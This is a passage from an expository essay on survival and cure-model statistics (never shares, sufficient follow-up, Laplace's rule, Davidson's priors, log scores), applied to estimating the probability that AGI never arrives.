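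In one such test, engineers kept 4,156 circuits at 80°C and 80% relative humidity for 1,370 hours, and 28 of them failed. If those were all the defective ones, the defective share is 0.67%. If the test caught only half of them, it is about 1.3%, and roughly 99% of the circuits are sound. But the number of failures also fits a model in which every circuit has the same constant hazard and none is immune. That model predicts that about 35% of the circuits would fail if the same conditions lasted ten years. The times of the 28 failures can help to choose between the two models, since defective circuits should fail early, followed by a long period with few or no failures. But the main reason to believe that some circuits are immune is what engineers already knew about how circuits fail.

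Even then, the parts are immune only to failures from that cause. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) builds on a model by Chan and Meeker in which defective units can fail early and all units can wear out. If d is the defective share, F₁(t) the probability that a defective unit has failed early by time t, and F₂(t) the probability that a unit has worn out, then

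S(t) = [1 − d·F₁(t)] × [1 − F₂(t)]

The first factor levels off at 1 − d, as in any mixture where a share of units never has the event. The second factor falls to zero, so the whole survival function does too. Every unit therefore fails eventually, even though most never have an early failure.

A defective group of hard drives can be difficult to detect from failure dates alone. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, Amer and Long (2026) analyzed records of 504,624 drives, 31,881 of which failed, at the storage company Backblaze. For each of nine successive years, they fitted models to the records from before that year and predicted the year's failures. The risk of failure fell early in a drive's life and rose at older ages, as it would if a few drives were defective and all drives wore out. But a model with two competing hazards that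 apply to every drive also described this pattern well, and several alternatives predicted about equally well. The records don't identify the physical causes of failure, so the pattern alone does not show that a separate defective group exists.

Accurate short-term forecasts also left long-term survival uncertain. Amer and Long found that models with similar three-year predictions gave fifteen-year survival probabilities that differed by up to 18 percentage points. Only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old, so even half a million drives gave little evidence about very old drives.

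### From thousands of units to one

The North Carolina study also shows how little evidence a single case provides. When Schmidt and Witte added a never share to the Weibull curve, the log-likelihood rose from −3405 to −3346. That gain of 59 is overwhelming evidence for a never share, because it means the fitting sample's record became e⁵⁹ times as probable. The gain was this large because the sample had 1,540 people. It averaged only 0.038 per person, so a typical person's record became only about 4% more probable.

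In North Carolina, hundreds of people in the fitting sample had already returned. Their return dates determined the shape of the arrival distribution, and from that shape one could calculate how many later returns to expect if everyone was going to return. The shortfall from that number gave the share who would never return. AGI has only one record, with no arrival in it, so there is no shape to extrapolate and no shortfall to measure. More years without an arrival, or more careful records of those years, would not change this.

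Data on even a large group predict only loosely what will happen to one member. Schmidt and Witte used people's characteristics to pick out the 1,127 in the check sample who seemed most likely to return to prison, but 532 of them (47%) did not. Of the 1,951 they predicted would stay out, 28% returned. Picking people at random would have given error rates of about 63% and 37% respectively, so the predictions were better than chance. The errors don't show that the underlying probabilities were wrong, because someone with a 55% chance of returning often doesn't. But Schmidt and Witte judged the predictions too inaccurate to justify keeping particular people in prison longer.

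The choice of group matters too. In a follow-up project, *Improving Predictions of Offender Recidivism and Patterns of Offender Crime*, Chung, Schmidt and Witte reported that the earlier models had predicted well for a random sample of released prisoners but poorly for young offenders, drug users and people with no prior convictions. Even these groups belonged to the population that the models described. A forecaster who borrows a never share for AGI from a collection of other inventions has to extrapolate much further, and has to justify including AGI in that collection.

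The integrated circuits are the most useful comparison because engineers believed that some would never fail mainly on the basis of an explanation of what causes failure. They could then check that explanation by testing 4,156 circuits. Estimating the chance that AGI will never arrive requires a similar explanation of what would permanently prevent it and how likely that is. Forecasters cannot run such a test, so their estimate can't be more reliable than their argument for it.

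## Why can never not be told apart from very late?

Watching thousands of units shows when events tend to happen, which watching a single unit can't. But if the record stops at some date, units that will have the event later look the same in it as units that never will. Even a perfect record of an unlimited number of units therefore can't show what share will never have the event.

### Many never shares fit one record

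Suppose researchers could watch an unlimited number of units until a horizon H. They would learn the survival function S(t) exactly for every date up to H and nothing about it after that. Now choose any never share π between zero and S(H), and give the units that can have the event this curve up to H:

S_u(t) = (S(t) − π)/(1 − π)

The curve S_u starts at one and never rises. It is still at least zero at H, because π is no larger than S(H). After H, it can fall to zero at any speed. The mixture formula, π + (1 − π)·S_u(t), then gives S(t) for every date up to H.

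These mixtures all have the same likelihood, because each unit's contribution depends only on the curve up to H, which is identical for all of them. With more units, we could estimate that part of the curve more precisely, but we would still learn nothing about the rest.

The forecasts of A and B are two of these mixtures. Both give a 24.15% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2100, and the table shows four of the ways to divide that chance between arrival after 2100 and never.

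| Never share | Probability of arrival after 2100 | The same, given that AGI arrives at some time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (forecaster B) | 24.15% | 24.2% |
| 10% | 14.15% | 15.7% |
| 20% (forecaster A) | 4.15% | 5.2% |
| 24.15% | 0% | 0% |

The never share can't exceed S(H), so a record up to H can put an upper limit on it. In the North Carolina prison study, 36.6% of the fitting sample had returned by the end of follow-up. Without an assumption about later returns, those data are consistent with any never share from zero to about 63%, which is why curves that fitted them could give such different forecasts for the next two decades. AGI is a single case in which the event hasn't happened yet. That isn't enough to determine S(H), so the record so far is consistent with any never share up to 100%.

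### A unique formula and a long enough wait

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine it uniquely. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the word that are easy to confuse in cure models.

One meaning concerns only the formula. Hanin and Huang, in a 2014 paper that the tutorial summarizes, asked whether two different pairs of never share and arrival distribution can produce the same survival function at every date. They can't if S_u, the arrival distribution's survival function, must fall to zero as t grows. One mixture's survival function then levels off at π₁ and the other's at π₂. If the two functions are equal everywhere, π₁ equals π₂, and the arrival distributions must match too. Hanin and Huang showed that mixtures built on the usual curves, such as the Weibull, gamma and lognormal, pass this test. A and B pass it too, since their survival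 functions differ after 2100. But the proof takes t to infinity, and every record ends at a finite date.

The other meaning concerns how long observation lasts. The standard condition, which Maller and Zhou gave in the early 1990s, is sufficient follow-up, meaning that the longest possible observation must last at least until the latest date on which any unit could have the event. If this condition holds, the level at which the observed survival curve flattens out is a sound estimate, in a large sample, of the share of units that never have the event. Otherwise that level is too high, however many units are in the study. Dobler and Musta (2023) explain in *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* that this is because, without an assumption about the shape of the arrival distribution, an event date after the study ends can't be distinguished from one at infinity.

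Almost no study strictly meets this condition. Under the exponential, Weibull, gamma and lognormal distributions, the event has no latest possible time, so it could always happen after a study ends. A formula can therefore be identifiable in Hanin and Huang's sense even though no finite record meets Maller and Zhou's condition.

### How a chosen curve fills in the unseen years

Researchers often fit a cure model anyway, and the software estimates the share of cases in which the event never happens, with a confidence interval. It can do this because the researchers have chosen a family of curves for the arrival times, and within that family the early part of a curve determines its tail.

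The exponential shows how this works. If arrival dates are exponential, the cumulative curve rises by less in each successive period of equal length, and always by the same factor. Call the curve's height at the start F₀ and its rises over two successive periods d₁ and d₂. The factor is d₂/d₁, and adding up the rises over all future periods as a geometric series gives the height at which the curve levels off:

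1 − π = F₀ + d₁²/(d₁ − d₂)

On forecaster A's curve, the probability that AGI has arrived is 69.17% at the start of 2076, 73.30% at the start of 2088 and 75.85% at the start of 2100. From the rises of 4.13 and 2.55 percentage points, the formula gives a final level of 80%, so the never share is 20%, which is correct. In principle, three readings from any stretch of the curve would be enough, even from three successive weeks.

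Forecaster B's curve passes through the same three points, so the formula also gives B a never share of 20%, although B's actual never share is zero. The formula gets 20% by assuming that the rises will keep shrinking at the same rate after 2100, an assumption B rejects. The formula is also wrong for the survival function 20/(20 + t). Under that function the event is certain to happen eventually, but the formula gives a never share of 12% from the function's values at the same three dates.

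A family of curves can still be useful if there is a good reason to choose it. For example, if doctors know how fast a type of tumor grows, they have grounds to expect late relapses to tail off in a particular way. The shape of the tail then comes from biological evidence that the statistician has added to the recorded data.

### Tests of sufficient follow-up

Since studies cannot meet the strict condition, statisticians have looked for signs that a study has come close. The oldest test measures the gap between the last event and the end of observation. If many units could still have the event, events in a large sample should keep occurring almost to the end, so a long gap suggests that few such units remain.

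Mudunkotuwa and colleagues work through an example with 261 leukemia patients from one arm of a trial, where the event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. The last event came on day 1,679, and the longest follow-up ended 980 days later, on day 2,659. The 980 days before the last event contained 19 events. If events had continued at that pace, the probability of a gap this long would be roughly (1 − 19/261)²⁶¹, or about three in a billion. The data also pass a newer version of the test, which uses the count of 19 directly and has a threshold of 9.4. The survival curve flattens at 32.7%.

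One patient can change the test's result. Had one more patient relapsed on day 2,600, the gap would have been 59 days, and that relapse would have been the only event in the 59 days before the gap. The same formula would then give 37%, and the trial would fail the test. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, list other faults. The original test too often declares follow-up sufficient when it isn't, as Maller and Zhou themselves noticed, and its result doesn't change consistently as a study gets longer. In simulations, even the newer version wrongly declared follow-up sufficient more often than it should.

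A method called RECeUS, which Selukar and Othus published in 2023, relies on a fitted model instead. The statistician fits several curves with and without a cured share and compares them by AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). If a cure model wins, the method checks that its cured share is above 0.025 and that the following ratio is below 0.05:

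r = S_u(end of follow-up)/S(end of follow-up)

The ratio r is the estimated share of uncured patients who have not yet had the event, divided by the same share for all patients. In the leukemia trial, a Weibull cure model had the lowest AIC and gave a cured share of 32.2%. Only 0.2% of uncured patients had not had the event by the end, so r was about 0.006.

That 0.2% depends on the assumption that the tail is Weibull. A log-logistic cure model, which has a much heavier tail, had nearly the same AIC (590.5, against 588.8 for the Weibull). Even when the chosen curve is exactly right, the wait needed can be long. For a large group of units with forecaster A's survival function, the ratio r would be 0.21 in 2100 and would not fall below 0.05 until 2140.

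Because some cancers occasionally return after 10 or 20 years, Yuen and Musta call follow-up practically sufficient if no more than a small share of the uncured, such as 1%, have yet to relapse. Their test assumes that the density of events does not rise again late on, and the user must name a time after which events are practically impossible. The test does not require a particular family of curves.

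If more than 1% of eventual relapses were still to come, they would have to happen between the end of the study and the named date. Because the density can't rise, its value at the end of the study would have to be at least the average needed to fit them in. Suppose a study lasts 10 years, 70% of patients are uncured, and doctors rule out relapses after year 20. The missing relapses would amount to at least 0.7% of all patients over 10 years, or 0.07% a year. If patients are clearly relapsing more slowly than that at year 10, follow-up is practically sufficient. If doctors rule out relapses only after year 50, the threshold falls to 0.0175% a year. With no final date, it falls to zero, so no study could pass. For AGI, A and B disagree about the final date. B's density never rises either, but B would name 3100 as the final date.

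Combining groups can hide a problem that this test would find in one of them. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, point out that follow-up may be sufficient for a whole sample but not for every group in it. Suppose there are equal numbers of uncured patients in two groups, and their times to relapse are exponential with means of one year and six months. After four years, 0.9% of these patients have yet to relapse, which meets the 1% limit, but in the slower group the figure is 1.8%. A collection of past technologies could have the same problem if most of them were quick to build and a few ambitious ones were not.

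Other statisticians try to correct for a short follow-up instead of testing for it. They use extreme-value theory, which classifies distributions by how their tails shrink. Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, use an estimator for a class that includes the Weibull, gamma and lognormal. The estimator takes the height of the cumulative curve at three equally spaced times, the last being the end of follow-up, and extends the curve with the same formula as in the exponential example above. The formula works for many curves in this class because their far tails behave like an exponential over short enough stretches. Heavier tails, such as that of 20/(20 + t), belong to another class and need a different estimator, so the user still has to decide which kind of tail the curve has.

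The correction is also most reliable when little correction is needed, because the estimate approaches the true share only as the end of follow-up approaches the last possible event date. Xie and colleagues test whether follow-up was long enough by comparing the corrected estimate with the uncorrected one, and they reject sufficient follow-up if the two are far apart. In one of their simulations, where 30% of patients were cured and follow-up was too short, the test detected the problem in 13% of samples of 400 patients and 94% of samples of 1,800. A small study can therefore pass the test because it has too little data to reveal the problem. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to presume that follow-up is insufficient until the data show otherwise, since wrongly judging it sufficient leads to a wrong estimate of the cured share.

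All these methods need some events to have happened already, so none of them works for AGI. The extreme-value formula, for example, would use a cumulative curve that is zero at all three times, so its correction would be zero divided by zero.

### What early estimates got wrong

Clinical trials show how much this matters when researchers have observed some events. In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, Othus, Bansal and colleagues fitted cure models to six leukemia trials run by SWOG, an American cancer research network. They used the data available when each trial first reported its results, then data with several more years of follow-up. In four trials, the early data gave a higher estimate of average survival than the later data. In one the early estimate was lower, and in one the estimated cured share barely changed. The early estimates were mostly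 too optimistic, but six trials is a small sample, and nobody could have known from one trial's early data whether its estimate would prove too high or too low.

In a real trial, the true cured share remains unknown even after the longer follow-up. Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *The Extrapolation Performance of Survival Models for Data With a Cure Fraction* by simulating patients, exactly 25% of whom were cured. Survival times for the uncured followed a Weibull curve with a mean of 2.33 years. They then fitted five cure models to samples of 100, 300 or 600 patients with two, four or eight years of follow-up.

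After two years, when about half of the uncured were still alive, no model estimated the cured share accurately. Estimates from the Weibull cure model, which had the right form, and from a more flexible version of it averaged between 30% and 35%. Two models whose parameters could drift over time gave about 45%, and a lognormal model gave less than 25%. Longer follow-up improved the estimates far more than larger samples did. By eight years, when almost all the uncured had died, all the estimates were close to the truth except the lognormal model's. It was still too low, although that model had fitted the observed years about as well as the others.

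Kearns and colleagues also fitted models that assumed no one was cured. With the smallest and shortest datasets, these fitted nearly as well as the cure models, so it was hard to tell from the data whether anyone was cured. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite these simulations alongside 2020 work by Grant and colleagues, who likewise found that estimates from early data could differ substantially from later estimates.

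In *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time* (August 2026), Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues try to calculate how much longer a study needs to run. They analyzed 30,743 men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 2016 and 2022, of whom 2,350 died of it. The longest follow-up was 6.9 years. At that point the observed survival curve was at 82.6%, but a Weibull cure model estimated the cured share at 76.9%, a larger difference than chance would readily explain. According to the fitted curve, about 31% of the men who would eventually die of the cancer were still alive.

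The extra time needed depends on how much uncertainty one accepts. The study would have to reach 12.7 years to bring that 31% below 10%, and 23.8 years to bring it below 1%. Bringing it below 0.5% would take about 27 years, which is 20 years more than the longest follow-up so far. If the survival curve for all patients only had to be within 10 percentage points of its final level, 5.1 years would have been enough.

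The paper's other dataset covered only 78 patients, all with an aggressive form of breast cancer. The last death from the disease came after about five years, and the longest follow-up was 13.6 years. The observed curve and the cure model gave almost the same estimate, 62.4% and 62.2%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few patients, but by every standard the paper applied, follow-up was long enough to distinguish never dying of the disease from dying of it very late. That was not possible for prostate cancer, even with more than 30,000 patients.

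These calculations are circular, as Silva-Resende and colleagues partly acknowledge. They use the Weibull curve to estimate how much follow-up is needed to check that same curve's tail. The estimate can be badly off when follow-up is short. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 patients and 75% of them cured, the average estimate was about three times the true figure, and estimates varied enormously between samples.

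Longer follow-up doesn't always strengthen the case for a cure model, either. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe 48 stem-cell transplant patients followed for up to 1.6 years, whose records gave little visual evidence of a cured share. When they cut the records off at one year, both the graph and the numerical checks supported a cure model. They suspect that reporting changed when the trial's active monitoring ended after a year. They advise starting with medical judgment about whether a cure is plausible, then looking at the curve, and only then running the tests. They add that there is still no agreed threshold for how far the strict condition can be relaxed.

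### What waiting can refute

If developers build AGI in 2060, and people agree that it counts as AGI, the claim that it will never arrive is false. But no wait, however long, can refute the claim that it will eventually arrive. After a thousand years without AGI, we would know only that the waiting time T is greater than a thousand years. "Never" requires T to be greater than any number of years, which no finite wait can establish.

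This applies to claims with no date. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2100 can be proved wrong in 2100, and forecaster B, who is certain of AGI by 3100, would be proved wrong if that year passed without it. If a forecast gives "never" a probability of 20%, neither an arrival nor a long wait contradicts it outright.

Evidence that an event will never happen can also come from sources other than waiting. A competing risk can settle the question, as human extinction would if it came before AGI was built. An argument from physics could also support "never", as it does for perpetual motion machines.

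A and B disagree about what will be observed between 2100 and 3100, even though no observation before 2100 could show which of them is right. But the distinction may still seem empty if B is replaced by someone who says only that AGI will come eventually and names no latest date, because no observation at any time could refute that claim.

Decisions can depend on what happens after the record stops. Dobler and Musta give an example with two treatments. Treatment A cures 20% of patients, and the others live for 24 months on average. Treatment B cures nobody, but patients live for 60 months on average. No uncured patient on either treatment lives beyond 120 months. Counting survival only up to month 120, the average is 43.2 months with A and 60 with B, so B looks better. Counting up to month 240, the average is 67.2 months with A and still 60 with B. The ranking changes because the longer count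 includes ten more years of life for the cured patients.

The same reversal can happen with the two AGI forecasts. Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2100 and a government has to decide whether to keep funding an agency that prepares for it. The chance that AGI arrives over the next century is 17% under A's forecast and 10% under B's, so a government that looks only a century ahead has more reason to keep the agency if it believes A. Over the next thousand years, the chance is still 17% under A's forecast but 100% under B's. The record up to 2100 is identical under both forecasts, but the right decision depends on which one is true and how far ahead the government looks.

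This answer works only for people who give weight to the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit a thousand years away is worth less than a trillionth of the same benefit today, so moving probability from the year 3000 to "never" changes almost nothing. Someone who cares about outcomes only up to 2200 needs only S(2200), which is 20.1% for A and 21.7% for B. The objection is right for that person, and how a forecaster divides those figures between later dates and "never" makes no difference.

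## How should belief in never change as years pass?

No finite record can determine the probability that AGI will never come, but a forecaster who has chosen one still has to revise it as the record grows. A year without AGI is certain if AGI will never come and slightly less than certain if it will, so each such year should raise the probability of never a little, by an amount given by Bayes' rule.

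### What a wait does to the odds

If the event will never happen, t years without it have probability one. If it will happen at some time, they have probability S_u(t), the survival function of the arrival distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on never by the ratio of the two:

π_t/(1 − π_t) = π/(1 − π) × 1/S_u(t)

Here π is the never share at the start and π_t is the never share after t years of waiting. Equivalently, π_t = π/S(t), where S(t) is the overall survival function. The formula depends only on this function, so forecasters A and C, who have the same S(t), revise the never share the same way even though they explain their 20% differently.

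A starts with a 20% probability that AGI never arrives, which is odds of 0.25. After 25 years without AGI, S_u, the probability of waiting at least that long if AGI does eventually arrive, is 0.368. Dividing 0.25 by 0.368 gives odds of 0.68, or a 40% probability of never. After 74 years, S_u is 0.052 and the probability of never is 83%. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, A's odds on never double every 17.3 years, and they pass 1 (a 50% probability) during 2060.

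Another forecaster also starts with a 20% probability that AGI never comes, but expects it to take 250 years on average if it does. That 20% rises to 22% after 25 years without AGI, 25% after 74 years, and 50% after 347 years. The two forecasters start with the same probability and see the same record, so their later probabilities differ only because of how soon each expected AGI to arrive.

Few people are sure of that speed. Suppose someone gives 20% to never, 40% to fast arrival with a mean wait of 25 years, and 40% to slow arrival with a mean wait of 250 years. After 74 years without AGI, fast arrival has fallen to 4%, while slow arrival has risen to 57% and never to 39%. That 39% is less than half of A's 83%, because a 74-year wait is also fairly likely if arrival is slow.

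A should keep the never share at 20% today, even though A knows that 25 more years without AGI would raise it to 40%. There is a 51% chance that AGI arrives within those years, which would cut the share to zero, and the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 20%.

Forecaster B starts with zero odds that the event will never happen, and those odds stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. B chose zero explicitly, but a forecaster can also choose it by accident, by using a standard rule for events that have not happened yet.

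### Why Laplace's rule leaves no room for never

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. Applied to AGI, his method assumes that each year has the same unknown chance p of producing it, and that before the first year every value of p between zero and one is equally likely. For a given p, the probability of n years without AGI is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). After n years without AGI, the probability that the next m years also pass without it is therefore

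(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. As m grows, the probability falls toward zero, however large n is, so someone who used the rule after a million years without AGI would still be certain that AGI would eventually arrive.

The certainty comes from the even spread over p. Any p above zero, even one in a billion, makes the event certain in the long run, so "never" requires p to be exactly zero. An even spread gives a probability of one in a thousand to values of p below 0.001 and one in a million to values below 0.000001, but none to p = 0 itself. Any other smooth curve over p also gives p = 0 no probability. To allow for "never", the forecaster has to put a separate lump of probability there.

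Philosophers met this problem when they asked whether observations can ever make a universal law probable. Zabell (1989) describes C. D. Broad's result about an urn of N balls. If the first m balls drawn are all black, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of (m + 1)/(N + 1) that every ball is black, which is small unless m is a large fraction of N. This is the formula above with balls in place of years. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 6.5% chance of reaching a thousand years without it. Zabell notes that the result was not new, but contemporaries saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability, and it helped prompt work by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys in 1919.

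Their remedy was the lump. As Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* explains, Wrinch and Jeffreys gave the general law its own share of the prior probability, so that a finite number of agreeing cases could support it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule with the same effect in 1932, and Jeffreys published essentially the same rule for finite populations a year later, according to Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. They write it as

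(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2)

One way to reach this formula is to put half the prior on the law and spread the other half evenly over p. After n agreeing cases the law has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The next case agrees for certain if the law is true, and otherwise with Laplace's probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Adding the two parts gives the product above. (The paper's abstract attaches the product to the law itself, but in this derivation it belongs to the next case.)

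"AGI will never exist" is also a universal law, since it means that every year will be a year without AGI. With Haldane's equal weights, 64 such years would make it 98.5% probable. Hardly anyone would accept that figure. It is so high mainly because the other half of the prior, Laplace's even spread, made 64 years without AGI very unlikely, and the size of the lump matters less.

### Davidson's estimate for AGI

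Tom Davidson worked through this problem in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into it each year and that nobody has built AGI. Laplace's rule would have told this person to expect AGI within a year with probability 50% and within ten years with probability 91%. Davidson considers that absurd for an ambitious research project and lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year instead. In the simplest version, with a first-year chance of 1/g, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(g + n), and the probability of getting through n years without AGI is

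(g − 1)/(g − 1 + n)

Laplace's rule is the case g = 2. The formula has the same form as 20/(20 + t) and also falls to zero. Davidson acknowledges that all these priors make AGI certain eventually if the effort put into it grows without limit. He therefore puts a starting weight of 20% on AGI being impossible and updates it on the 64 failures from 1956 to 2020.

The table combines his results with two additions worked out from the same formula, namely the second column and the bottom row.

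| Chance of AGI in first year | No AGI by 2020, if possible | Weight on impossible in 2020 | AGI by 2036, starting weight 0% | AGI by 2036, starting weight 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% | 1.1% |

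For the bottom row, multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 65 gives 16.25, or 94%. Davidson reports 92% for this case elsewhere, without giving the settings. Using 64 failures reproduces every figure in his own table, so the method is not in doubt, but getting 92% would require about 45 failures, or a first-year chance of 41% instead of 50%. The difference matters little because both figures are far above the 29% that follows from a first-year chance of 1 in 100.

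The last column rises and then falls. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy if it was possible at all should by 2020 have been less hopeful about the next 16 years than someone who thought it would be fairly hard, because their best explanation for the failures is that AGI is impossible. Davidson finds such large updates implausible, and considers this a strong reason to keep the first-year chance below 1 in 20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1 in 100.

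That inference is reasonable, but the large updates also depend on having only two hypotheses. An optimist from 1956 could instead conclude that AGI was possible but much harder than it had looked. If they start with the same 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and split the rest equally between first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, their probability that it is impossible rises to only 31% by 2020.

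The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. In one version, Davidson counts a new trial each time the total years of work by AI researchers grows by 1%. With fast growth in the number of researchers, the 20% rises to 33% if the count starts in 1956 but only to 25% if it starts in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Someone who thinks earlier researchers never had a real chance should learn little from their failure.

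Davidson at first thought that revising these weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example with a button. Alex gives a 50% chance that the button can never make a sound and a 50% chance that each press makes one with probability one half. If Alex never revises those weights, each press has a 25% chance of a sound, so three silent presses in a row have a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But Alex also gives permanent silence a 50% chance, and it can't be more probable than three silent presses. Forecaster A would make the same mistake by announcing a 20% never share and a 3.2% yearly hazard every year. After about 50 years at that hazard, the probability that the event still hasn't happened would fall below the 20% never share.

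In his final estimates, Davidson gives a starting weight of 10% to AGI being impossible in the central and optimistic cases, and 20% in the pessimistic case. The central case gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The weights on impossibility differ slightly from the probability that AGI never arrives. He raised them partly to cover the view that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of effort would almost certainly fail, which implies that AGI will come late, not that it never will. They also leave out the chance that a permanent ban or a catastrophe stops the work.

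Davidson's priors can also leave a large chance of an extremely long wait for AGI without assigning any probability to "never". If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, each 1% increase in their total work after 2100 takes longer than the last. Davidson calculates that this leaves a 41% chance of no AGI after 1.2 million years of effort, though in theory that chance still falls to zero.

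### The objection to a constant chance

Critics of the report have focused on its assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an extreme example. If people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, the model implies that AGI was as likely in any ancient year as it is now. Davidson addresses this by weighting each year in proportion to the population or economic growth of the time, which gives early years less weight.

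One academic reviewer pointed out that the yearly chance of AGI would change if an anti-AI government came to power, or if one country attacked another that seemed about to build AGI. The same reviewer objected to merging several priors into a single probability, since the result no longer shows how little confidence it deserves. Both points apply to the probability of never. A lasting ban would lower the chance of AGI in every later year at once, and a forecaster who reports only a 29% probability of never hides that equally defensible settings give 21% or 37%.

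Davidson answers the constant-chance objection at greater length in a reply to two other reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. The report's main defense is a comparison with models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. If a constant-chance model and a step model give the same probability of AGI within the first hundred years, their yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two after about fifty years. The step models give almost no chance of success at the start, but after fifty years someone using them can't tell whether one step remains or nine.

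This defense works for the person in isolation, who can't see any steps, but everyone else can see at least some. Davidson says his framework is less useful where people can measure progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

Suppose AGI requires ten steps in a fixed order, and each step, if possible, takes ten years on average. There is a 20% chance that one of the steps is impossible, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. After 74 years there is still no AGI.

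- A forecaster who sees no steps and assumes a constant chance, with the same average wait of 100 years, raises the never share from 20% to 34%.
- A forecaster who knows about the ten steps but can't see which are complete raises it to 24%, since even ten possible steps would take more than 74 years about four times in five.
- A forecaster who has just seen the eighth step completed lowers it to about 5%. Eight of the ten places where the obstacle could have been are now ruled out, which leaves 0.04/(0.04 + 0.80).

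If 25 years of work on the ninth step then bring no success, the third forecaster's never share rises back to 25%. For this forecaster, only the years since work on the ninth step began now count against AGI, because the completed steps account for the 74 years before that.

The result depends on which steps might be impossible. If only the tenth step could be, completing the first eight would leave the probability of never at 20%. People who agree on what AI systems have achieved can therefore disagree about whether those achievements make AGI more likely ever to arrive, because they disagree about whether the achievements included the hard part.

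### What else should move the never share

The same rule applies to other evidence. It multiplies the odds on never by the ratio of the evidence's probability if AGI will never come to its probability if AGI will come. Davidson deliberately leaves out the evidence that bears most directly on whether AGI is impossible, including the achievements of AI research, claims about physical limits and theorems from computer science.

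A valid proof that AGI is impossible would settle the matter, but forecasters would know only that experts had accepted a proof. The experts might have missed an error, or the theorem might describe an idealized machine that nobody needs to build. Suppose experts would come to accept such a proof with probability 50% if AGI is impossible and 1% if it isn't. If A's 20% on never comes entirely from the chance that AGI is impossible, an accepted proof multiplies the odds of never by 50 and raises the never share to 93%. If accepted proofs were more often mistaken or irrelevant, making the 1% figure 10%, the never share would rise only to 56%.

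Partial success, by contrast, lowers the probability of never, but only the part that comes from the event being impossible. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, with 10% for its being impossible and 10% for something permanently preventing it. A system then succeeds at a range of tasks, and this success is four times as likely if AGI is possible as if it is impossible. The 10% for impossibility drops to 2.7% and the 10% for prevention rises to 10.8%, so the total is 13.5%. If the success also made a lasting ban or a catastrophe more likely, the total could fall by less, or even rise.

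Missing abilities are a reason to expect AGI later, but they don't make "never" more likely unless there is separate reason to think that one of them might be impossible. Davidson considers three independent parts of AGI that are all still missing after 64 years and applies Laplace's rule to each. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%, but the chance by 2120 is still 22%, and AGI remains certain to arrive eventually because Laplace's rule makes each part certain to arrive.

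## How should a log score treat probability on never?

Bayes' rule keeps a forecast consistent as the years pass, but it doesn't measure how good the forecast was. A scoring rule does this by turning a forecast and an outcome into a number. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so higher is better, though many papers put a minus sign in front so that lower is better. According to Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*, every score on the forecasting site Metaculus is a type of log score.

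A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The log score is strictly proper for ordinary dates (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025). A forecast that also gives some probability to never is harder to score, because the score has to combine a probability density over dates with a probability for never, and no amount of waiting can confirm that the event will never happen.

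### Putting dates and never on one scale

Time is continuous, so the probability of an event at any exact moment is zero. For dates, the log score instead uses the density, which is probability per unit of time. Forecaster A, who gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and otherwise expects it after 25 years on average, has a density of 0.0118 per year at the 25-year mark. If AGI arrives then, A scores ln 0.0118, or −4.44. If AGI never arrives, A scores the logarithm of a probability rather than a density, which is ln 0.20, or −1.61.

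Densities can also be greater than one. Someone who puts 90% on a single week has a density of about 47 per year in that week, and scores +3.85 if the event happens then. Someone who is certain the event will never happen can't score above zero.

The log score still works when the outcome can be either a date or never. A density depends on how we measure the size of a set of outcomes. For dates we use length, so a two-year period has size two. We can include never by adding a point at infinity and giving it size one. The forecast then has density f(t) at each finite date and density π at infinity, and the total probability is one. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2026) add an extra point in the same way for outcomes outside the range being scored.

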